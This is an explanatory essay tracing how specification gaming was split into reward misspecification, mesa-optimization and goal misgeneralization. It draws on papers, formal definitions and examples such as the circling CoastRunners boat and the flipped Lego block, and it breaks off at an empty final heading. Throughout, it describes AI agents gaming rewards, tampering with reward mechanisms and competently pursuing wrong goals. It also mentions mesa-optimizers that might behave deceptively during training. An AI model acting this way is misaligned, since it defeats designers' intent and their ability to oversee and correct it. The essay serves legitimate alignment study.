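# How goal misgeneralization split specification gaming into separate hypotheses

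## The single explanation in use before 2019

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies its stated objective literally but not as its designers intended. AI safety researchers have collected dozens of examples, including a simulated boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race. Until about 2019, they usually explained such behaviour by saying that the designers had given the system the wrong objective. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers named two further hypotheses, mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization, in which a system can acquire an unwanted goal even though its objective was correct.

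### Rewards and policies

Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual framework. At each timestep, an agent takes an action in its environment, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The designers supply the reward function, which is the rule that produces this number. The agent's policy maps the history of actions and observations so far to a probability for each possible next action.

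For example, the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) resemble tiny board games, none larger than ten cells by ten. The agent can move left, right, up or down. In several of them it loses one point per step, gains 50 points on entering a goal cell, and has at most 100 steps. A policy that walks to the goal in ten steps collects about 40 points, while one that bumps into a wall for the whole episode collects −100. Training aims at a high total, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. If the successive rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the quantity to maximize is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a little below 1 (0.99 in the gridworld experiments).

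A neural network with many adjustable parameters computes the policy. At first the agent acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely; the gridworld agents trained for a million timesteps. The reward function shapes the finished agent only through these adjustments. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training stops, the agent's actions depend on its learned parameters and no longer depend directly on the objective the designers used to train it.

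### What training checks

The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets while it learns, together with how often each occurs. The test distribution is the range it meets afterwards, in an evaluation or in real use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) labels the first p₀ and the second p*. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. For example, a speech recognizer that learned from clean recordings will do badly on noisy ones, and the paper adds that it will often be highly confident in its mistakes.

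Training can select only on what happens under p₀. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states this formally, though it is an ordinary fact about machine learning and much older than the paper. Let f_θ be the function that a network computes with parameters θ, and let s(f_θ, D_train) be its score on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but lead to different behaviour on the test data. Which of them training produces then depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a given network and algorithm to settle on some solutions more readily than others, and on accidents such as the parameters' random starting values. A high training score therefore shows that the agent does the right thing in the training situations, but not why it does so or what it will do elsewhere.

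Researchers who train image classifiers have long held out some of their data for testing, but this was uncommon in reinforcement learning. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the field's most common benchmarks usually used the same environments for training and testing, which reveals little about generalization. They built a platform game that generates levels automatically, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000.

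The test levels still came from the same generator as the training levels. Such a test catches an agent that has memorized particular levels, but it can't catch one whose policy relies on a feature that every level shares. So in the years when researchers were collecting the best-known examples of misbehaving agents, most experiments gave them little chance to see an agent stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

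### Two definitions of specification gaming

In April 2018, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna combined several lists of unintended AI behaviour into one master list. It began with 30 entries, and other researchers kept sending more. Krakovna defined specification gaming as finding a solution that literally meets the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem the designer intended. The definition covered both reinforcement learning agents that exploit a reward function and evolutionary algorithms that exploit the fitness measure used to select candidate solutions. Krakovna conceded that the category was somewhat vague, and included only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor.

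The 2018 text also attributed this behaviour to a poorly specified objective. Adding a case to the list therefore recorded that an agent had done something skilful and unwanted, and also assigned the fault to the objective. A contributor who sent in an amusing video had no separate step for checking whether the objective was at fault.

Two years later the list had about 60 entries. In *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's website, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and later writers usually cite this definition. They attributed the behaviour to misspecification of the task, not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. For algorithm developers, they considered it a good sign, because the algorithm had found a new way to achieve exactly what the designers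 asked for. They predicted that even a slight misspecification would matter more as algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

Krakovna and colleagues used "task specification" broadly, however, to include the reward function, auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attributed this to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, which they counted as task misspecification. They also considered a learned reward function misspecified if its model of human preferences generalized poorly to new cases.

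The explanation's claim depends on how broadly one defines "misspecification". In the narrow sense, it is a flaw in the reward function, and researchers can test for it by checking whether the unwanted behaviour scores well under the function as written. In the broad sense, a task is also misspecified if the reward function is flawless but the training levels are unrepresentative, because the designers chose the levels. It is then hard to describe a failure of a trained system that would not count as misspecification.

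*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), also from DeepMind, took the broad sense further by counting the training algorithm itself as part of the specification. If a designer wants an agent to ignore interruptions but picks an algorithm that makes the agent sensitive to them, the designer has misspecified the training process in this sense. The paper also listed distribution shift as a form of misspecification, because the designer may not have settled what the agent should do in situations outside training. This usage is defensible, but it means that a statement such as "this was a case of misspecification", in a text from these years, does not necessarily imply that anything was wrong with the reward.

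### Earlier divisions

Researchers had drawn finer distinctions before 2019. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. They classed reward hacking, their name for much the same thing as specification gaming, as a problem of wrong objectives, which lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They put distribution shift in a separate category for systems whose formal objective is correct but whose training data are insufficient or badly chosen. A third category, between these two, covered objectives that the designers can evaluate correctly but only by using a lot of resources.

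An imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess may disable its vision, and more data would not help. The robot may also try to wash a pet with soap if it has never encountered one, but more varied experience would plausibly help with that mistake.

The idea that a system could have a correct objective and still behave badly was therefore in print from the start. Amodei and colleagues expected that, after a shift, mainly the system's beliefs would go wrong. They described this class of problems as one in which the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect. In one of their examples, an agent overloads a power grid because it confidently and wrongly perceives that a region is short of electricity. This failure doesn't require the agent to have acquired a different goal.

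*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned the division into a formal test. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function R*, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues called an environment a specification problem if R and R* differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. Distribution shift fell into the robustness class. To study it, they trained agents to cross a lava lake by a bridge and then moved the edges of the lake by one cell. Two standard learning algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the altered version. The agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall until time ran out. This was a capability failure, meaning that the agents stopped acting competently, and it fitted the general expectation that trained systems become clumsy when their situation changes. The test could hardly have shown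 that a system might stay skilful while pursuing the wrong goal, since the layout contained no rival goal.

A vocabulary for that possibility did exist by 2018. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, then at DeepMind, distinguished three specifications, which Shah and colleagues later restated as objectives:

- The ideal objective is the hypothetical description of good behaviour that the designers have in mind.
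- The design objective is what they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system in fact does.

A mismatch between the ideal and design specifications is a mistake in writing down the task, while a mismatch between the design and revealed specifications means that the system's behaviour departs from the objective as written. Ortega and Maini called the second kind of problem emergent, and a typical example was tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. Leike and colleagues described a related "reward-result gap" in their reward modeling paper, which Hubinger and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own problem. A learned goal that differed from the reward would have fit the second category, but people who used the scheme applied that category to other problems.

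### Dates

The older explanation and its successors overlapped for several years, and a surprising number of people wrote about both. Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization and the DeepMind post that came out ten months later, in 2020. Four of the nine people who wrote that post, including Krakovna, also co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already supplied the experiments that made the term known.

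| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues list reward hacking and distribution shift as separate problems |
| November 2017 | Leike and colleagues publish the gridworlds |
| April 2018 | Krakovna posts the list of specification gaming examples |
| 2018 | Ortega and Maini distinguish ideal, design and revealed specifications |
| June 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues introduce the term mesa-optimization |
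| April 2020 | Krakovna and colleagues give the broad definition of task specification |
| March 2021 | Kenton and colleagues list distribution shift as a form of misspecification |
| May 2021 | First version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| October 2022 | Shah and colleagues extend goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning |

The older account is still in use. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois in spring 2026 describe reward hacking as an AI learning to maximize its reward function in ways the designers did not imagine, and give "specification gaming" as another name for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places reward hacking under the task of specifying the desired behaviour, which it separates from the task of building a system that meets the specification.

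### The agent as a pursuer of its reward

Explaining misbehaviour by a faulty reward makes it easy to assume that a successfully trained agent pursues the reward it was given. Leike and colleagues came close to saying this in 2018: "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for". They saw this as one advantage of learning a reward function separately from the policy, because users could then inspect the function to check whether the agent's intentions matched their own. They also noted in the same paper that trained systems perform poorly outside their training distribution, but treated this as a practical difficulty that did not contradict their approach.

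The argument for the approach concerned optimal policies. If any aligned behaviour is possible, there exists a reward function whose optimal policies all produce aligned behaviour. This is correct, but an optimal policy is by definition one that does best by the reward function in the whole environment, including the parts training never visited. The trained policy has only scored well on a sample of that environment, and the argument does not establish that it will match an optimal policy elsewhere.

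The belief also affected which problems seemed urgent. In the gridworlds paper, Leike and colleagues argued that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because an agent has an incentive to become more robust if doing so earns it more reward. A faulty reward function gives an agent no incentive to repair the fault. They tentatively concluded that specification problems should have higher priority. Their argument works only if the agent is pursuing reward. An agent that had learned a different goal, one that merely coincided with reward in training, would have no reason to change its behavior when pursuing that goal no longer earned reward.

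If an agent acts skilfully, the reasoning went, it must be doing what its reward favours, so if its behaviour is unwanted, the reward must favour something unwanted. Leike and colleagues accordingly called reward gaming a clear indicator of a loophole in the reward function. This diagnosis is sound for behaviour that emerges during training and scores well there, and anyone can confirm it by checking the score. The score no longer supports the diagnosis when the behaviour first appears after training, in a situation where no reward ever acted on the policy.

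## What the two new hypotheses say

Mesa-optimization is a claim about the computation inside a trained model, while goal misgeneralization is about how the model behaves in new situations, whatever happens inside it.

### Mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Learning algorithms are optimizers in this sense because they search through settings of a network's parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did that. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, so of two systems with identical behaviour, one can be an optimizer and the other not.

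Most neural networks are like the bottle cap, in that training has shaped them to do well on some measure without giving them a search process of their own. But a network could learn to search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and selecting the best. There would then be two optimizers: the learning algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer, and the trained network, which they call the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a separate agent inside it.

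They distinguish three objectives:

- The base objective is the measure by which the learning algorithm selects a model. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the expected total reward.
- The mesa-objective is the measure by which a mesa-optimizer selects its own outputs. No programmer writes it down.
- The behavioural objective is the goal that the system's behaviour appears to pursue. Formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, would recover.

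If θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy, O for an objective and E for an average over situations, the relation between the first two is:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The right-hand part of the formula describes a network that follows whichever policy scores best on its mesa-objective. The left-hand part describes a learning algorithm that picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects this choice only through the policy it leads to, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the network always finds the best policy for its objective.

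Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment as the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment as the problem of making the base objective match the designers' intended goal. Explanations based on a faulty reward function concern only outer alignment.

They also proposed a toy model of why a network might learn to search. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The learning algorithm has P bits of optimization to use, and each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search when it runs uses f(x) of those bits, and the learning algorithm divides the rest evenly among the N situations. Each situation then receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. An extra bit of search by the network is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits from the learning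 algorithm, so a more varied environment should favour mesa-optimizers.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model rests on questionable assumptions. Their case was theoretical, and they presented no confirmed example of mesa-optimization, which they expected mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because "optimizer" had no precise general definition and tools for inspecting networks were limited.

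### Learning a proxy from a correct reward

In Hubinger and colleagues' simplest example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an alternative objective that gives 1 for reaching something red always gives the same score. If the designers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the doors, which they call robust alignment, go reliably to the red objects, which they call pseudo-alignment, or fail to do anything useful.

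The training mazes contain no information that could distinguish doors from red things as the goal. In another example, the training data contain the distinguishing information, but it doesn't help. Pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. The reward arrives ten seconds after each press, which shows that it comes from the light and not the press. But the learning algorithm selects only on actions, so it can't favor a mesa-optimizer that maximizes light over one that maximizes button presses, because both act the same way.

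A proxy can also correlate with the intended goal because one causes the other. A cleaning robot might have the objective of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floors, so the robot scores well in training, but later it may scatter the dust to sweep it up again. Another robot might have the objective of collecting dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans it, but later the easiest source may be the soil of a potted plant.

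Hubinger and colleagues suggested several reasons why training might favour a proxy over the base objective. Pursuing a proxy may take less calculation. People who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas people who dislike pain can skip this step. Because there are many possible proxies, one may also have a shorter description than the base objective. A proxy may also need fewer working parts before it starts to improve the score. These are conjectures, and they presented the comparison with evolution only as an analogy.

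In one of their hypothetical cases, a cleaning robot starts to misbehave when its knowledge improves. Its objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well until it discovers the mistake. Perfect beliefs would cause this robot's failure, whereas in 2016 Amodei and colleagues had described failures under distribution shift as ones that perfect beliefs would prevent.

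### The 2021 choice of definition

By 2021, researchers were using "inner alignment" in two senses. Some reserved it for mesa-optimizers, as the 2019 paper did. Others applied it to any trained system that stayed competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Each sense went with a different way of dividing up the alignment problem.

In the objective-focused approach, which Evan Hubinger developed, researchers first ask whether a model that performed perfectly on the training objective, given unlimited data, would behave well. They then ask whether the actual model's behavioural objective matches the training objective. In the generalization-focused approach, which Rohin Shah favoured, they first ask whether the model behaves well on the training distribution, and then whether it behaves acceptably everywhere else. Describing a model as having goals is useful in this approach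 only if it helps predict what the model will do.

For example, suppose a careless programmer had rewarded the agent in the mazes with red doors for reaching red things. Every reward during training would have been the same, so with the same random starting values, training would have produced exactly the same agent. Under the objective-focused approach, the two cases differ because one programmer wrote a good objective and the other a bad one, but under the generalization-focused approach they are alike, because the rewards each function would have given in mazes with blue doors had no influence on the agent.

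The objective-focused approach also has trouble with the behavioural objective, because every system has one. As Hubinger and colleagues had already pointed out, one can always construct an objective that equals 1 if a system behaves as it actually does and 0 otherwise. A bottle cap and an agent that keeps bumping into a wall would both satisfy such an objective perfectly. Every failure would then count as the pursuit of a wrong goal rather than a lack of capability.

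The two obvious repairs each create a new problem. If the method for inferring goals allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which express an odd preference. If it uses only a limited sample of behaviour, many goals will fit the sample but imply different actions in the next situation. Proponents of the generalization-focused approach therefore accepted that failures range from plain incompetence to the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, with no sharp boundary between them.

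The researchers who published the first experiments in May 2021 called their result an "objective robustness failure". They avoided "inner misalignment" because readers might have thought the experiments demonstrated mesa-optimization. Shah then suggested "goal misgeneralization". The 2022 version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, adopted this name to prevent confusion with reward misspecification and avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), traces the distinction behind the name to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated "benign" failures, in which a system stops acting capably, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective.

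### Agents and devices

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a reinforcement learning agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize some reward R′ other than the reward R it trained on. They make "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, the record of its states and actions. In the first, the policy is an agent that pursues some reward function, and in the second, it is a device that responds to observations by a fixed rule and has no goal.

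Each explanation assigns the trajectory a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the first line, η_agt(R) is the prior probability of the reward function R, before any behaviour is observed, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The sum runs over all reward functions under consideration. The second line has the same form, with devices d in place of reward functions. By Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the new environment. One can then infer which goal the policy appears to have, since the probability of R given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

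Some objective fits the behaviour of any system, even a bottle cap, but this comparison favours the agent explanation only if goals that were reasonably probable beforehand predict the behaviour better than simple rules do. The result therefore depends on the priors the researcher chooses for goals and for rules.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each accessible square was a possible goal, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere, and all goals had equal prior probability. They modelled an agent as heading for its goal but sometimes moving at random, and averaged over every rate of random moves from 0 to 1. A device could observe only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. They compared four types of trajectory. The second and third columns below contain negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more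 probable trajectory.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training conditions, goes to the fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal has moved, goes to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start has moved, wanders at random unless it meets the old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal has moved, goes to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

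The calculation separates purposeful movement from wandering, but not the policy that goes to the goal's old position from the one that goes to the new position, since both are almost certainly agents. Only the reward on the test distinguishes those two policies.

Langosco and colleagues also generated the trajectories by rule, for instance by taking the shortest path to the old goal, rather than with trained networks, so the check shows that the definition sorts clear-cut cases as intended. They did not compute these probabilities for the video-game agents that made the paper known, and instead proposed a goal that fitted what each agent did. They acknowledged that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

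The definition also leaves open how low a "low" reward must be. For this reason, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, describe it as only semi-formal and note that Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference value. The reference value matters because a system can fall short of the best possible score and still be useful. Marklund and colleagues suggest comparing a system's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it.

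### Capable of the intended goal

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, including those that don't use reinforcement learning. They begin with two parameter settings that both score well in training but behave differently at test, then add conditions about capabilities and goals. A model is capable of a task in some situation if one can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning.

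Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The model does not have to represent the other goal internally. When choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues also required the other goal to be a non-trivial task, which excludes objectives such as behaving like a bottle cap.

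Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require that the system could have pursued the intended goal. Shah and colleagues added this requirement because they regard a system's inability to do what its designers want as a capability failure, even if the system does something else well.

An assistant that learns to book flights by watching a user called Alice illustrates the definition. The assistant describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 for yes, 0 for no). It multiplies these by three weights, θ = [θ_cost, θ_stops, θ_night], adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. Alice's true weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. Training finds weights that reproduce her past choices.

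In each of two past choices, Alice took the first of three flights. The table gives the totals under her true weights and under another set, [1, −5, 2].

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Total with [−1, −5, −3] | Total with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, A (booked) | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| First choice, B | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| First choice, C | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice, A (booked) | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
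| Second choice, B | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice, C | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights rank flight A highest each time, so both have a perfect training score. Alice happened to take the only non-stop flight on both occasions, so the data reveal little about her views on price and night travel. But an assistant with the weights [1, −5, 2] acts as if she likes expensive night flights. Suppose it later chooses between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice's weights score them −4 and −12, so she would take the day flight. The learned weights score them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight. In the test case that Shah and colleagues use, it picks the worst flight by Alice's standards.

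In this toy system, changing the weights directly counts as quick tuning. Someone could set the assistant's weights to [−1, −5, −3], so it is capable of choosing as Alice would, and its mistake is goal misgeneralization. If Alice had wanted the flight with the fewest daytime legs, the mistake would have been a capability failure, because the assistant has no feature for that. The learned goal isn't unique, since weights of [0.999, −5, 2] would explain the assistant's behaviour equally well.

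The same example also fits an older label. In their 2020 post on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues counted a learned reward function as misspecified if it generalized poorly to new cases, and the assistant's weights are such a function. The labels differ because the 2020 post used "specification" more broadly than the 2022 paper.

### The score on the training reward

Langosco and colleagues give a simple test for telling reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward function used in training. The behaviour scores well if the reward function is at fault, and badly if the system has misgeneralized, because the system is then pursuing a different goal.

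Shah and colleagues describe a case that clearly passes this test. An agent in a simulated 3D world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses reward for visiting them in the wrong one. During training, an expert bot that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than a policy of random moves, even though it could observe its past rewards. The reward function penalized wrong orders throughout, so it can't have been what made following this bot attractive.

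A low score alone does not establish goal misgeneralization. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and also scored badly. Shah and colleagues class this as a capability failure because the agent was no longer doing anything coherent. Identifying goal misgeneralization therefore also requires evidence that the system is still competent. Neither the score nor that evidence shows whether the system is a mesa-optimizer, which depends on its internal computation.

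| Explanation | Score of the unwanted behaviour on the training reward | Is the behaviour still competent? | Does it imply internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | High | Yes | No |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low | Yes | No |
| Misaligned mesa-optimizer in a new situation | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Capability failure | Low | No | No |

The test is harder to apply if a system never stops learning. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. It eventually became good enough to clear most of its environments, and its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent had experienced up to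 a given moment as its training data. But cutting down the last tree does earn reward at that moment, and it scores badly only if one adds up the reward over a long enough period.

The test also assumes that the reward function returns a definite reward in the new situation. A few lines of code that detect a door will do so anywhere, but when the reward comes from human feedback, somebody has to ask the people concerned or guess what they would have said.

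The explanations can also apply together. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly from it. They add that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Tampering passes the score test if the score is the reward the system receives, where it does very well, but it may do badly if the score is the reward the untouched function would have produced.

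Official documents now usually separate the two causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as separate ways misalignment can arise. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no better at finding the right answer. Its example of misgeneralization is the agent that ran past a coin in the 2021 experiments.

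### Disagreement over how the hypotheses nest

Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the learned model runs a search with an explicitly represented objective. Langosco and colleagues consider them distinct phenomena. A system can misgeneralize without running any search, and a mesa-optimizer can have the correct objective and cause no misgeneralization. They say their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization.

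By the 2019 definitions, Langosco and colleagues are right. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly allow for robustly aligned mesa-optimizers, whose objective agrees with the base objective in every situation. Such a system would be a mesa-optimizer without goal misgeneralization, so mesa-optimization can't be a subset of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' claim is true only of mesa-optimizers whose objective differs from the base objective in a new situation.

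Langosco and colleagues add that even a mesa-optimizer with the right objective could be a problem if it pursued that objective by undesirable means. For example, a system that tries to make accurate predictions might make self-fulfilling ones. A mesa-optimizer could also behave deceptively within the training distribution, where their definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't apply. But they concede that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, a misaligned mesa-optimizer and a misgeneralizing system may be the same thing.

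An experiment showing that an agent competently pursued the wrong goal is direct evidence of goal misgeneralization, but at most indirect evidence of mesa-optimization, because a network with no internal search could have behaved the same way.

### When training leaves the goal ambiguous

A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), states more exactly when a wrong goal can survive training. It represents an environment as a graph of causes and effects, together with the agent's decisions and a utility function U, the training objective. The environment is ambiguous between U and another utility function Ũ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies on every distribution available for training. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on some possible distribution, every policy that maximizes Ũ does very badly by U.

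By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for U on the training distributions but, on new ones, is optimal for some Ũ and very poor by U. They then prove that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and could output any agent that is optimal on S, it may output one that misgeneralizes. The result doesn't give the probability of this happening, and it assumes that the training method is not biased toward any of the agents that do equally well. Real methods have inductive biases, which may make the intended goal much more or much less likely than the alternative.

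Goal misgeneralization can occur even when some training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible on the true goal. They let α be the share of such levels in training and β the larger share after deployment, and they scale each level's total reward to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy on every level then loses at most α on average during training. So if training stops within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy after deployment but falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

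For example, suppose one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, and training gets within a thousandth of the best score. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the agent can lose more than half of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training instead on levels chosen by an adversary that looks for the agent's largest shortfall, and they prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. The proof requires the reward to be reliable in the distinguishing levels. They note that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases, and misspecification would then undermine this remedy for misgeneralization.

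Friedl and colleagues give an example in which the two are hard to separate. An agent learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's feedback, which is always right during training. Outside training, some of the code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The agent may have learned to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and the training data fit both. Friedl and colleagues treat the second outcome as a failure of generalization. But if the engineer graded the agent's answers about the subtle bugs, the predicted opinions would get full marks. By the score test, the reward was misspecified, even though all the feedback the agent received was correct.

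## Boat race, Lego block and ruler: examples collected before the split

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race motorboats around a course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games and trained an agent with the game's score as its reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, with no direct reward for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

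### The boat's reward and the block's

Krakovna and colleagues attributed the circling to badly designed reward shaping. A shaping reward is an extra payment for steps towards a goal, which makes learning easier when the final reward is rare. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of shaping is safe. Designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the distance covered along the track. They then pay the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount. Over an episode of T steps, the payments add up to:

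Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel out, so the total shaping reward depends only on the first and last states. A boat that circled back to its starting point would gain nothing from the lap, because it would lose on the way back what it had gained on the way out. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the total is the same for all policies, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat gets a reward for each target it hits and no penalty for turning back, and the targets reappear.

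The same flaw appears in much older experiments. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, includes a simulated bicycle from 1998 that earned reward for moving towards its destination but lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. It also includes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it.

The Lego case comes from a 2017 DeepMind paper by Ivaylo Popov and colleagues. A robot arm had to place a red block on top of a blue one, and part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

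A reader of Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 post asked why the arm hadn't put the red block upside down on the blue one, which would have raised the bottom face even further. They replied that their description had been misleading. The agent received a fixed shaping reward once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up, so flipping the block was enough. Stacking it upside down would have been harder and earned the same reward.

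This correction matters because, if the reward had grown with height, the arm would have given up reward by stopping at a flip. That would have been some evidence that it had learned to flip blocks rather than to seek reward. With a fixed threshold, the arm had no further shaping reward to give up.

### Why the label survived

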